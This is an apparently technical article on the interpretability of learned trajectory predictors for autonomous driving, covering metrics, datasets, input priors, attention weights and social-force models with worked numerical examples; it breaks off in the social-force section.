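# Interpretability of Learned Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Driving

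## What trajectory predictors do and what it means to understand one

A trajectory predictor is a learned model, usually a neural network, that forecasts where a road user will move over the next few seconds. In an automated car, it runs after the perception software, which detects and tracks everything moving nearby, and before the planning software, which chooses the car's path. The planner uses the forecasts to reject paths that could end in a collision. Forecasts for vehicles typically extend three to six seconds ahead, according to *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

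An older family of predictors extrapolates with an equation of motion, for instance by assuming constant speed. Such a predictor needs no training and anyone can understand it, but Dai and colleagues put its useful range at about one second. Beyond that, motion depends heavily on how people respond to lanes, lights and one another, which networks can learn from recordings of traffic. However, nobody wrote down the rule that the network learns. Interpretability research tries to recover parts of that rule from the trained network, or to build networks in which some parts of it are known beforehand.

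Suppose car A is driving at 10 m/s, 25 m behind car B, which is driving at 5 m/s in the same lane. Both are approaching a crossing where a pedestrian, P, is waiting at the kerb. A predictor forecasts that A will brake. Most drivers would agree, but we cannot tell from the forecast alone whether the network predicted braking because of B, P, or something no driver would think of.

### The task

A is the target agent here, the road user whose future the model predicts, and B and P are its neighbours. Write X for the past states of all three, where a state is a position and often also a velocity, an acceleration and a heading. Write I for the context: the map, the traffic signals, fixed obstacles. Write Y for A's positions y₁, y₂, …, y_T over the next T time steps. The predictor has to estimate

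P(Y | X, I),

the probability of each possible future for A, given what the car has observed. Any particular driver usually turns up in only one scene of the training data, as Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, point out, so the network cannot learn how A drives. It has to learn how road users in general respond to their own past and to their neighbours.

The output is a distribution because the same past can lead to quite different futures. A might brake behind B, or hold its speed and brake late, or pull out and overtake. A model that may give only one answer, and that training punishes for its average error, will tend towards a compromise between these, possibly a path that no driver would take. Most current predictors therefore output several alternative futures, called modes, each with a probability. With K modes the distribution becomes a mixture,

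P(Y | X, I) = π₁ p₁(Y | X, I) + … + π_K p_K(Y | X, I),

where πₖ is the probability of mode k, and pₖ describes how the path may scatter around that mode. Some networks output the parameters of such a mixture directly. Others draw random samples and pass each one through the network to get one possible path.

Predictors also differ in whose future they predict. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, distinguish marginal prediction, which forecasts one agent while taking its neighbours into account, from joint prediction, which forecasts several agents together. In the scene above, A's most likely future, taken alone, might be to hold its speed, and B's might be to stop for P, but the cars would collide if both happened. A joint model can assign that combination a low probability, whereas separate marginal forecasts don't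 give probabilities for combinations.

### Three modules

Makansi and colleagues describe a general three-part design that covers most of the predictors in use when they wrote. The scene shows what each part does.

A history encoder ψ compresses each road user's recent track into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For A, this is Fᴬ = ψ(Xᴬ). For a long time, the encoder was usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary.

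An interaction encoder ξ then takes the target agent together with one neighbour at a time and produces an embedding for the pair: Eᴬᴮ = ξ(Xᴬ, Xᴮ) for the two cars, and Eᴬᴾ = ξ(Xᴬ, Xᴾ) for A and the pedestrian. Who counts as a neighbour is a design decision, often a cut-off distance. The model next merges the pair embeddings into one, in the simplest case by averaging:

Ēᴬ = (Eᴬᴮ + Eᴬᴾ) / 2.

Averaging already loses information that a human reader could use. Eᴬᴮ and Eᴬᴾ each belonged to an identifiable road user, but in general nobody can recover the two from their average alone.

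Finally, a decoder ϑ turns the two summaries into a future path, Ŷ = ϑ(Fᴬ, Ēᴬ), or into several paths with probabilities. Predictors for road traffic usually also encode the map and use it as another input.

Real models do not always separate these parts. AgentFormer, a transformer model, encodes each agent's history and its interactions together. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) notes that AgentFormer's accuracy fell when its developers modelled either in isolation. Even so, the three-part description is still a good guide to where to look. If P influences the forecast for A, information must get from P's track to A's decoder, and in the modular design it passes through the interaction encoder.

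### Measuring error

Researchers mostly score predictors by comparing the forecast with what the road user then did. Two measures dominate, and both look only at the mode that came closest to the truth. For a single agent,

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷᵏₜ − yₜ‖ and minFDE = minₖ ‖ŷᵏ_T − y_T‖,

where ŷᵏₜ is the position that mode k gives for time t. The first is the average distance between path and forecast over the whole horizon, the second the distance at the final step.

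Suppose the predictor gives A two modes, braking with probability 0.7 and holding speed with probability 0.3, and A in fact slows down at a steady 2 m/s². Distances in metres along the lane, measured from A's present position, might be these:

| Time | What A did | Braking mode | Constant-speed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 s | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 s | 21 | 23 | 30 |

The braking mode is off by 0, 1 and 2 m, an average of 1 m. The constant-speed mode is off by 1, 4 and 9 m, an average of about 4.7 m. So minADE is 1 m and minFDE is 2 m.

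A worse model could predict the same two paths but give braking a probability of only 0.1. Its minADE and minFDE would be the same, because neither formula includes the probabilities, but a planner that relied on it would plan for A to keep going without braking. Adding modes can also improve a model's scores, because each extra path is another chance to land near the truth and can never raise the minimum, so scores are comparable only between models with the same number of modes.

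Negative log-likelihood (NLL) partly fixes this. It is −log of the probability density that the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. If we score only the final position and treat each mode as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, the model that put more probability on braking scores about 2.5, and the one that put more on constant speed scores about 4.4. NLL also penalizes false precision. If the first model had predicted a standard deviation of 0.5 m, its 2 m miss would have raised its score to about 8.6.

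None of the three measures depends on how the model made its forecast. A network that predicts braking from B's low speed gets the same score as one that predicts it from the shrinking gaps between A's last few positions. Recordings of ordinary traffic may do little to distinguish the two because, as Makansi and colleagues observe, a road user's own past is informative most of the time, while interactions are rare and brief, though they can be crucial.

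### The recordings, and where predictors sit in a car

What a predictor can learn about interactions depends on the data. The main datasets differ considerably in size and purpose. The figures below for the first two come from Makansi and colleagues, and those for the driving datasets come from Abdel Madjid and colleagues.

| Dataset | What it holds |
|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes; the standard test for pedestrian prediction |
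| Stanford Drone Dataset | More than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and cars on a university campus |
| PIE | Six hours of driving video, with estimates of what pedestrians intend to do |
| nuScenes | 1,000 urban scenes with camera, lidar, radar and detailed maps |
| Argoverse 1 | 324,557 scenarios of 5 seconds, with maps |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds |
| Waymo | More than 100,000 scenes, 570 hours of driving |
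| Lyft Level 5 | 170,000 scenes of 25 seconds, 1,118 hours |

Researchers usually run open-loop tests on these recordings, comparing the model's forecast with the recorded path without letting the forecast affect any driving. In a closed-loop test, the predictor runs inside a complete driving system, so a bad forecast can make the car swerve or stop for no reason. Open-loop tests also tend to start from clean tracks. Abdel Madjid and colleagues warn that real tracks are often noisy and incomplete, so a strange forecast on the road may come from perception rather than the predictor.

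Some driving systems have no separate predictor to examine. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor input into the car's own path. In their 2025 survey, Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Tesla's predictor as an end-to-end model that forecasts from camera footage, whereas Waymo keeps perception, prediction and planning as modules that its engineers can test one by one. Aurora, which automates trucks, detects objects and forecasts their paths in one step and adds rules of the road as constraints. They caution that outsiders can hardly establish which algorithms these companies run, so these descriptions may not be accurate.

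In a modular system, a person can read a prediction such as "A brakes, 70 per cent" and compare it with what A did. An end-to-end network might not contain an explicit prediction like this, and if it does, someone has to find it first.

### Four questions about one forecast

Someone who asks for an explanation of the forecast that A will brake may be asking any of four questions: which outputs the model could have produced, which inputs it uses, what some variable inside it means, or why it made this prediction in this scene. Much confusion in the field comes from answering one of these questions and claiming to have answered another.

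Arithmetic can sometimes show which outputs are possible. Suppose the network outputs only an acceleration, with braking limited to 8 m/s², and a fixed equation turns accelerations into positions. A then needs at least 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s, so no forecast can have it stopping in one metre, whatever the rest of the network does. Anyone can verify this limit without running the model, and it holds even for scenes that nobody has recorded, but it gives no information about P.

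One can test whether the model uses P by deleting P from the input and running the model again. If the forecast changes, P mattered in this scene. A diagram of the network is not enough to establish this, because a connection from P to A shows only that P can influence A. Makansi and colleagues reported that several well-known models made no use of neighbouring agents on the standard benchmarks. The result can also differ from scene to scene, so "the model uses pedestrians" is a claim about an average unless someone specifies which pedestrians.

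Designers name some of the variables a model computes between input and output. One model has a variable for "intention", and another has attention weights, the learned shares with which one element's information enters the representation of another. The name records what the designers had in mind. To show that a variable actually represents, say, the speed at which A is closing on B, someone would have to check that it tracks that speed across many scenes and that changing it by hand changes the forecast the way a change in closing speed would.

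The last question, why the model makes this prediction, is the hardest, as the scene with A, B and P shows. If only B or only P is deleted, the model may still predict that A will brake, because the one that remains is enough to produce that prediction. Someone who tries only single deletions will therefore conclude that neither matters. Deleting both is necessary to show that either one was enough. A "why" question also usually implies a comparison. Why A brakes rather than holding its speed may have a different answer from why A brakes now rather than two seconds later, so an explanation is hard to check if it leaves the comparison unstated.

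### Built in or examined afterwards, convincing or true

There are two broad ways to get answers. One is built-in interpretability, which means constructing the model so that some part of it has a known meaning or a known limit, like the braking limit above. The other is a post-hoc audit, which examines an existing model, whether or not it was built to be interpretable. Deleting P and running the model again is a very small example of such an audit.

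The international standard ISO 24028, as cited in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2025), similarly sorts explanations by whether they arise before, during or after the model is built, and by whether they concern one case or the whole model. The paper surveys methods used during model building. It also quotes ISO 22989, which defines explainability as a system's ability to express important factors influencing a decision "in a way that humans can understand".

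Under that definition, an explanation must cite factors that influenced the decision, and a person must be able to follow it. An explanation can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

The explanation "A will brake because P is about to cross" is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the forecast stays exactly the same when P is removed from the input and also when both B and P are removed. "The model predicts braking for nearly every car at this spot on the map, whoever is around" sounds wrong as an account of driving, yet it may be a perfectly faithful account of the model. An engineer would much prefer this second explanation because it exposes a fault that the first one hides. Asking people whether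 they find an explanation helpful therefore does not test its faithfulness. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model's inputs or internals.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations has become more pressing with predictors built on large language models, which can write out reasons for their forecasts. Dai and colleagues regard this as a new layer of transparency. It may be, but a written reason is also an output of the network. A fluent sentence about yielding to pedestrians is almost bound to sound plausible, so its faithfulness needs the same testing as any other explanation's.

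### Where human knowledge can enter

Built-in interpretability depends on priors, which are human knowledge about motion, roads or behaviour that designers put into a model instead of leaving the model to learn it. In 2021 Karniadakis and colleagues, writing about physics and machine learning in general, sorted the ways of adding this knowledge into three groups. Observational biases enter through the training data, inductive biases through the network's architecture, and learning biases through the learning procedure, above all the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. "Bias" here is a neutral term for a push towards some solutions.

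Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, distinguish choices of data, architecture and loss by how they affect the set of functions a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Choosing the data leaves this set unchanged but makes training favour some of its members. Changing the architecture changes the set itself, and can remove every function that breaks a given law. Changing the loss leaves the set unchanged but steers the search towards one region of it. The paper therefore associates architecture with hard constraints, which the model cannot break, and the loss with soft constraints, which training encourages but the model can still break.

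Structural priors, which are fixed in the architecture, are not always hard constraints, because they may exclude a great deal or almost nothing. The braking limit excludes every impossible stop. An interaction encoder with a connection from P to A is also part of the architecture, but the network can still make no use of P. Okanovic and colleagues note that some predictors mix the output of a physical model with learned features and pass both through further layers, so the final path is not guaranteed to obey the physics. It is safer to ask exactly what each prior rules out.

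In a 2024 review, Okanovic and colleagues applied the scheme to motion prediction, grouping methods under data, model design and model optimisation. They made one change, counting the form of the output as part of the data, because a path drawn on a map is easier for a person to judge than a list of coefficients. They caution that a model with readable inputs and outputs can still be a black box. Most of the methods they found belong to model design, which includes graphs of road users, attention, simulated social forces and equations of motion. Physical terms in the loss were much rarer than motion models inside the network, and the review rates them as less explanatory. It found no method that used knowledge of traffic to set a network's starting weights.

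The same piece of knowledge can go into any of the three places, with different consequences. For example, cars do not drive through one another. A developer can add simulated near-misses to the training data, which will probably make forecasts in which A passes through B rarer but won't rule them out in any particular scene. Adding a penalty for overlapping paths to the loss addresses the problem more directly, but an unusual scene may still produce an overlap. If the decoder caps A's position at B's rear bumper, no forecast will show A going through B.

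Drivers do sometimes run into the car in front, which makes that last option less attractive than it sounds. If the cap also forbids contact, the model can never predict that A is about to hit B, and the planner gets no warning. Abdel Madjid and colleagues similarly point out that a predictor has to allow for people breaking traffic rules, since they speed, cross solid lines and run red lights. A hard constraint lets a person know for certain what the model will not predict, but it is only as good as the knowledge used to write it.

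## Priors in the input

Before a predictor is trained, its designers choose its inputs and their format. These choices are priors too, since they rest on a view of what matters in traffic. They are fairly easy to inspect, because anyone with the preprocessing code can list what goes into the network.

### Images or lines

Designers can give a predictor the map and tracks as a picture. They draw the scene from above, with colours for lanes and crossings and boxes for road users, and pass it to a convolutional network, the kind normally used for photographs. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) built such a predictor as a baseline in *VectorNet*. Its input was a stack of pictures, one for each past moment, each 400 pixels across. On the Argoverse recordings, each picture covered 130 m, so the pedestrian P would have been about two pixels wide.

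VectorNet itself receives lines. It treats every lane boundary, crossing outline and track as a polyline, a chain of short straight pieces, and each piece enters as

v = [start point, end point, attributes, j],

where the attributes hold such things as the object type, a timestamp or a speed limit, and j is the number of the polyline that the piece belongs to. Car A's track is one polyline and car B's is another. The first stage of the network compresses each polyline into a single embedding, and the second lets the polylines exchange information. Up to that exchange, every embedding belongs to something a driver could name.

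Both models received the same map features, so the comparison is mostly between input formats. On Argoverse, VectorNet's error three seconds ahead was 3.67 m, compared with 4.49 m for the best image-based model, and it had 72,000 parameters compared with 246,000. Part of the gain came from an extra training task, reconstructing hidden parts of the scene, but without it VectorNet's error was still 3.84 m. On the developers' own dataset, which contains many stationary cars, both formats had an error of 1.00 m, and VectorNet was slightly worse without the extra task.

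LaneGCN, which Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting*, builds more knowledge of roads into its input. It cuts lane centrelines into short pieces and lists for each piece its predecessor, its successor and its left and right neighbours. A layer then computes

Y = XW₀ + Σᵢ AᵢXWᵢ, with i ranging over predecessor, successor, left and right.

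X holds the features of all the pieces, and Aᵢ is a table of ones and zeros marking which pieces are i-type neighbours of each piece. Wᵢ holds the learned weights for that type of link, so the network can treat the lane ahead differently from the lane to the left. Only a lane that a car may legally move into counts as a neighbour, so an oncoming lane has no link even if it is a metre away. In a picture, the two lanes would be adjacent strips of pixels. However, LaneGCN's decoder outputs unconstrained coordinates, so it can still forecast A in the oncoming lane.

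According to *D2HDMap* (2026), vector maps have since become the favoured format, partly because grids don't record each element's direction or identity and represent overlapping roads badly. Many newer maps are estimates that a network makes from camera images while the car is driving. The input may therefore include a lane that doesn't exist, and any explanation that mentions that lane repeats the mistake.

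The input format affects interpretability because it determines which units an explanation can use. With vectors, an engineer can delete B, or one right-turn lane, and report what changed. With an image, a method that scores individual pixels might highlight a patch near the crossing, and the engineer would have to guess whether the patch represents P, the painted stripes or the kerb. The difference is mostly one of convenience, since anyone who controls the program that draws the image can redraw the scene without P. Okanovic and colleagues consider both formats understandable to humans and leave open which gives better forecasts.

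The vocabulary also has gaps. If the model receives P only as a track labelled "pedestrian", no faithful explanation can attribute a predicted sudden stop to P being a child or looking at a phone. Abdel Madjid and colleagues mention both as factors that affect how people walk.

### Coordinates and ready-made quantities

VectorNet places the origin at the target agent's last observed position and rotates the axes to match the agent's heading, and LaneGCN does nearly the same. In the opening scene, A is therefore at (0, 0) and B at (25, 0) whether the recording comes from Pittsburgh or Miami.

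Schöller et al. (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that networks without a map learned the usual walking directions of their training scenes from absolute coordinates and applied them where they didn't hold. They trained two networks on recordings from four places and tested them on a fifth. In one place, Hotel, most people walk up or down the image, while elsewhere most walk across it. When tested on Hotel, networks given absolute positions had an average error of 1.59 m. Giving them only the displacement between steps reduced the error to 0.45 m, and also rotating the training tracks at random reduced it to 0.30 m.

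A model that predicts braking for nearly every car at one spot on the map may have learned to associate braking with that spot's coordinates. Agent-centred coordinates make this harder because they don't identify the spot's position on the map. If the map is also part of the input, the network might still identify the spot from the shape of the junction.

Designers can also calculate quantities that they believe drivers respond to and supply them as inputs. LaneGCN, for example, uses the difference between two positions as an input whenever it combines a road user's information with that of a lane piece or another road user. Another such quantity is the time to collision, which is the time until contact if neither car changes speed. If car A is travelling at 10 m/s and is 25 m behind car B, which is travelling at 5 m/s, the closing speed is 10 − 5 = 5 m/s and the time to collision is 25 /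 5 = 5 s. A network could compute the closing speed from the tracks, but nobody would know where inside the network to find the result. If designers supply the time to collision as an input, a person can read it, change it to 2 s and see what happens to the forecast.

Such summaries also discard information. A gap of 50 m closing at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of 5 s too, so a network given this time instead of the gap and closing speed could not distinguish the two situations.

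A hand-made feature can even be a complete forecast. For example, a simple physical model could predict that A will be at 10, 20 and 30 m, and the network could correct that prediction. One of the mixed predictors in Okanovic and colleagues' review takes its physical input from a model of traffic shockwaves, the waves of braking that travel back through a queue. People can understand what such an input means without knowing how it affects the final path. Okanovic and colleagues also report that hand-made features for road users often made forecasts less accurate. Some designers therefore let the network learn its own features, which makes its later operations harder to explain.

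### What never enters cannot matter

The choice of inputs also supports a guarantee, which is probably the most useful thing about it. Let s(X, I) be what remains of the scene once the designers have selected the inputs, and f the network. The forecast is

Ŷ = f(s(X, I)).

If two scenes differ only in something that s leaves out, f receives the same input for both and must give the same forecast, or the same distribution of forecasts if it samples randomly. This holds for any weights training might produce, so checking it doesn't require running the model.

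Selecting neighbours by distance is a common case. Take the opening scene two seconds later, with both cars still at their original speeds. A has closed the gap to B from 25 m to 15 m, and P is standing at the kerb 25 m from A. If the model's input includes only neighbours within 20 m of A, it contains B's track but not P's. Moving, turning or deleting P cannot change the forecast for A as long as B's track stays the same and P stays outside the radius. If the model predicts that A will brake, P is therefore not the reason.

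Suppose that B's driver has noticed P and slowed from 5 to 3 m/s over the last second. B's track is in the input, and the slowing is evidence of something ahead. A network trained on many such scenes may well predict that A will brake, and its forecasts will then differ between recordings with a pedestrian at the crossing and recordings without one. The guarantee still holds for P's own record but not for P's presence in the world, because without P, B would not have slowed and the input would have been different. The map can also provide indirect evidence of pedestrians, since a marked crossing suggests them even when the input contains none of their tracks.

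A second kind of leak comes from the network's architecture. P is only about 10 m from B. If the model updates B's embedding with everything within 20 m of B, and then updates A's embedding with B's, P's track reaches A's forecast in two steps. To prevent this, the radius has to apply to the whole input for A, not just to one layer.

LaneGCN limits both what enters the model and how information moves inside it. Its input includes only road users and lanes within 100 m of the target agent. Inside the network, information from a road user passes directly to lane segments only if they are within 7 m, but it then travels along the lanes to other road users. Liang and colleagues found that, in a model without a map, letting road users exchange information directly cut the final error for the best of six forecasts from 1.66 to 1.29 m. When the route through the lanes was already present, adding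 the direct exchange cut the error only from 1.10 to 1.08 m. Blocking the direct exchange therefore doesn't remove the influence of other road users, because their information can still travel through the lanes.

Predictors can also select neighbours by rules other than distance. Okanovic and colleagues describe a pedestrian predictor that includes a neighbour only if the neighbour falls within the target's estimated field of view. As a result, when one person walks behind another, the person in front may count as a neighbour of the person behind, but not vice versa.

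Designers who exclude information from the input also assume that it is unimportant. At 10 m/s, a driver who brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m to stop. With a 20 m radius, P enters the input half a second after A should have started to brake. Liang and colleagues point out a similar gap in LaneGCN, which received centrelines and their connections but no traffic lights. The model could predict that a car would stop for a red light only from the car's own slowing or from other cars that had already stopped.

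### Available is not the same as used

Excluding P from the input guarantees that P's track has no influence on the prediction, but the track may have no influence even when it is included. In 2019, the constant-velocity result made researchers in the field uncomfortable about this limitation.

Schöller and colleagues compared neural predictors with constant-velocity extrapolation, which takes the displacement between a pedestrian's last two positions, Δ = p_t − p_{t−1}, and repeats it for every future step. The rule uses no earlier history, neighbours or map. The researchers tested both approaches on the five ETH and UCY scenes, where each model observed 3.2 seconds of walking and predicted the next 4.8. They tested the neural models only on scenes left out of their training data. Some of these models draw 20 random forecasts and are scored only on the best, so the researchers added a version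 of the rule that varies the walking direction at random, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

| Model | Forecasts scored | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED, a recurrent network | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM, which uses neighbours | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Constant velocity, random directions | best of 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
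| Social GAN | best of 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie, which uses neighbours and scene images | best of 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

The averages slightly overstate the rule's advantage. Social GAN had lower error than the rule in three of the five scenes and higher error in the other two, including Hotel. Coordinates also explain part of the gap. With displacements and random rotations, RED's average error fell to 0.41 m, almost level with the rule's. Even so, the extra information helped remarkably little.

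To find out why, Schöller and colleagues added the past tracks of the twelve nearest neighbours to the networks' input. This made the average error worse, raising it from 0.41 m to 0.45 m for RED. They then supplied the neighbours' true future positions, which no real system could have, and the error was still 0.44 m. They concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either unpredictable or too weak on average to affect the score. Another possibility is that these fairly simple networks used the extra input poorly. One of them predicted a path straight through a group of people standing still, even though its input included their future positions.

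*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five newer networks on the same scenes. When scored on the best of 20 forecasts, AgentFormer had an average error of 0.23 m, compared with 0.52 m for the constant-velocity baseline. But when each network made a single forecast, none beat the baseline, and the closest, Trajectron++, had an error of about 0.56 m. The newer networks had become better at producing a set of forecasts that includes one close to the true path. It is hard to say how much understanding that takes, because random directions alone had improved Schöller's constant-velocity rule from 0.39 to 0.28 m. The two papers report different baseline figures, so errors should be compared only within each paper.

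Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, got similar results with recordings from an automated car in Tartu, Estonia. With one forecast per pedestrian, constant velocity had the lowest average error, 1.61 m; with ten forecasts, the best network, GATraj, reached 0.92 m. The only network that received a map did worst. However, all of the networks had been trained on other datasets, so the test also measured how well they generalized to a new place and tolerated imperfect tracking.

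*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still applies the rule to pedestrians on straight paths, in a planner for robots that move among people. The rule is so simple that its weakness is easy to find. P is standing still, so Δ is zero and the forecast keeps P at the kerb indefinitely. Uhlemann and colleagues found that standing people were the main reason the baseline beat the networks, which tended to predict that they would walk. In the case they show, every method failed when someone changed from standing to walking or back. That change matters most to a car approaching a crossing, but failing to predict it hardly affects the average error over all pedestrians.

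For cars, a learned model can do much better than constant velocity. On Argoverse, whose creators selected scenes such as merges and crossings, constant velocity was off by 7.89 m after three seconds, and VectorNet by 4.01 m. Much of the improvement comes from the map. When Gao and colleagues trained VectorNet without its extra task and with only the target's past, the three-second error on their validation data was 5.24 m. Adding the map reduced it to 3.94 m. Adding the other road users reduced it by only another 10 cm, to 3.84 m, even though the scenes had been chosen for being interesting.

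One reason why neighbours add so little is that the target's own past often already reflects their influence. Suppose A's driver sees B and P and starts to brake at 2 m/s². Measured every half second, A's displacements shrink from 5 m to 4.75 m and then 4.25 m. A network can continue that series and correctly predict braking without using B or P, because A's driver has already reacted to them. The neighbours carry information that A's track lacks only in the short interval between B or P giving a reason to brake and A's driver responding. If the response takes a second and the data have a step every 0.4 seconds, two or three training examples from this encounter end in that interval. In all the others, extrapolating A's track works, so training does little to favour a network that uses the neighbours. The neglect of neighbours that Makansi and colleagues reported would fit this explanation.

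Designers could use the exclusion guarantee to block this shortcut. A network that receives only A's latest displacement has no deceleration to extrapolate. When Schöller and colleagues retrained their two pedestrian networks on a single displacement, the average errors did not rise. Zabolotnii and colleagues cut the history from eight steps to two, and the error of one network, SGNet, rose from 1.39 to 2.19 m. But they cut it after training, so the result shows that the trained network depended on the missing steps, not that a network trained without them would do worse. Even without the history, a network may still not use P, because it can predict that A will hold its speed and be right on most stretches of road.

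## Interaction layers with graphs, attention and social forces

If a network uses P's track at all, it usually does so in an interaction layer, which combines the embedding of the target agent, A, with those of its neighbours. Designers have built these layers in several ways, partly so that people can inspect them. Some designs show which neighbours could have influenced A, and others assign each neighbour a number. Someone asking about P wants to know how far P moved the forecast, which neither kind of design necessarily shows.

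### Pooling and graph edges

Unlike a plain average of the neighbours' embeddings, social pooling preserves their rough positions. Alahi and colleagues introduced it for pedestrians in *Social LSTM* (2016). The model lays a grid over the ground around the target agent and adds up the embeddings h of all neighbours in the same cell:

H(m, n) = Σⱼ hⱼ, with j ranging over the neighbours in cell (m, n).

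The grid then goes into the target's own LSTM. If the cells to the target's left contain zeros, a reader can tell that nobody was there. But the grid merges two people in the same cell into a single sum, and it doesn't show how much each cell affects the forecast, because that depends on the weights that process the grid afterwards.

Some later models take the maximum of each number across the embeddings instead of the sum. If B's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and P's is (0.2, 0.6), the result is (0.9, 0.6). The first number comes from B and the second from P, but what the numbers mean is still unknown.

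Pooling doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (Shi, 2026) reports an average error of 0.72 m for Social LSTM on the ETH and UCY recordings, compared with 0.69 m for an LSTM that received only the target's own steps.

A graph keeps information about each neighbour separate for longer. Each road user is a node, and an edge connects every pair that may exchange information directly. Shi describes each edge by four numbers, which give the neighbour's position and velocity relative to the target. In the opening scene, the edge between A and B would be (25, 0, −5, 0), because B is 25 m ahead and A is closing the gap at 5 m/s. The network turns each edge into an embedding and combines the embeddings only at A's node. Because the edges stay separate until then, an engineer can delete one, or change −5 to 0, and run the model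 again.

The graph is weak evidence of which agents influence each other. An edge only makes influence possible, and even without an edge between two agents, information from one can still reach the other through a third.

### What an attention weight measures

Attention adds a number to each edge. From A's embedding, the layer computes a list of numbers called a query, q. From each neighbour's embedding, it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The better a neighbour's key matches A's query, the larger its weight:

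αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d), output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the key. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like a ranking of who matters. Many papers on trajectory prediction present them as one.

However, the layer passes on the products αⱼvⱼ, not the weights. Suppose for simplicity that each value is a single number, and that B has weight 0.8 and value 0.1, while P has weight 0.2 and value 2.0. B then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and P contributes 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, so P supplies five-sixths of the output even though its weight is a quarter of B's.

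Even these contributions don't show how much each neighbour affects the forecast. In a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, each layer adds its output to the target's existing embedding. If the same entry of that embedding is 10, the neighbours together change it only to 10.48. Later layers may then amplify the change or cancel it. B's value may also contain information about P if an earlier layer has mixed the two.

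In 2019, language researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changed the output. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In the traffic scene, this would be like swapping the weights of B and P and still getting the forecast that A will brake. It would then be hard to claim that the model predicts braking because B had the larger weight.

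In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time while leaving the rest of the network fixed. Training adjusts the attention weights and the rest of the network together, so there may be no trained model that behaves like the altered one. For a fairer comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same outputs as the original with different attention weights. They then transplanted the attention weights from the original and from these new models into a simpler network. The original weights helped that network more, which suggests that they carried information about the task. But on some tasks, a model with equal weights for every word did about as well as the original, so there was little for attention to explain.

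The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed that one output may have several acceptable explanations if the goal is only a plausible account. An engineer who needs to know whether the car would have braked without P needs more than a plausible account, and can't get the answer from the attention weights alone. Both papers studied text models, so they don't establish how often weights mislead in traffic models, but the arithmetic with B and P applies to both kinds of model.

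Tang (2022), in *Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction*, also warns that explanations from attention networks can be ambiguous and misleading. The dissertation uses sparse attention to diagnose predictors that fail to use information from their neighbours. Sparse attention can make a weight exactly zero, while the formula above can only make it tiny. A weight of zero is much easier to interpret than a weight of 0.2, because it means the layer takes nothing from that neighbour, however large the neighbour's value is.

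### Forces that add up

With social forces, the number attached to each neighbour is its contribution. Helbing and Molnár proposed the model in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (1995), long before neural predictors. It treats a pedestrian's acceleration as a sum,

F_total = F_drive + Σ F_repulsion + Σ F_attraction.

The first term draws the pedestrian towards a goal at a preferred speed. The second has one part for each neighbour or obstacle to avoid, and the third covers attractions such as a friend walking alongside. All three represent how strongly people tend to change their motion, rather than physical forces.

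Suppose someone walks at 1.0 m/s, prefers 1.4 m/s and adjusts their speed with a time constant of 0.5 s. The driving term is (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.8 m/s². If a person ahead contributes −0.3 m/s², the walker accelerates at 0.5 m/s². The equation shows the neighbour's effect directly, and deleting the neighbour would confirm it exactly by raising the acceleration to 0.8 m/s², at least for that moment.

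The repulsion comes from a potential around each neighbour, which falls off with distance like V₀ exp(−b/σ). V₀ sets its strength and σ its range. The distance b takes the neighbour's motion into account:

2b = √((‖d‖ + ‖d + vΔt‖)² − (‖v‖Δt)²),

where d points from the walker to the neighbour, v is the neighbour's velocity, and Δt is one time step. For a neighbour standing 3 m away, b is simply 3 m. If the neighbour is walking towards the walker at 1 m/s and the step is one second, b falls to about 2.4 m. If the neighbour is walking away, b is about 3.5 m. With V₀ = 1 and σ = 1 m, the potential is 0.086 for the approaching neighbour, 0.050 for the standing one and 0.031 for the departing one. The force points down the slope of this potential, and the full model reduces it for people outside the walker's field of view.

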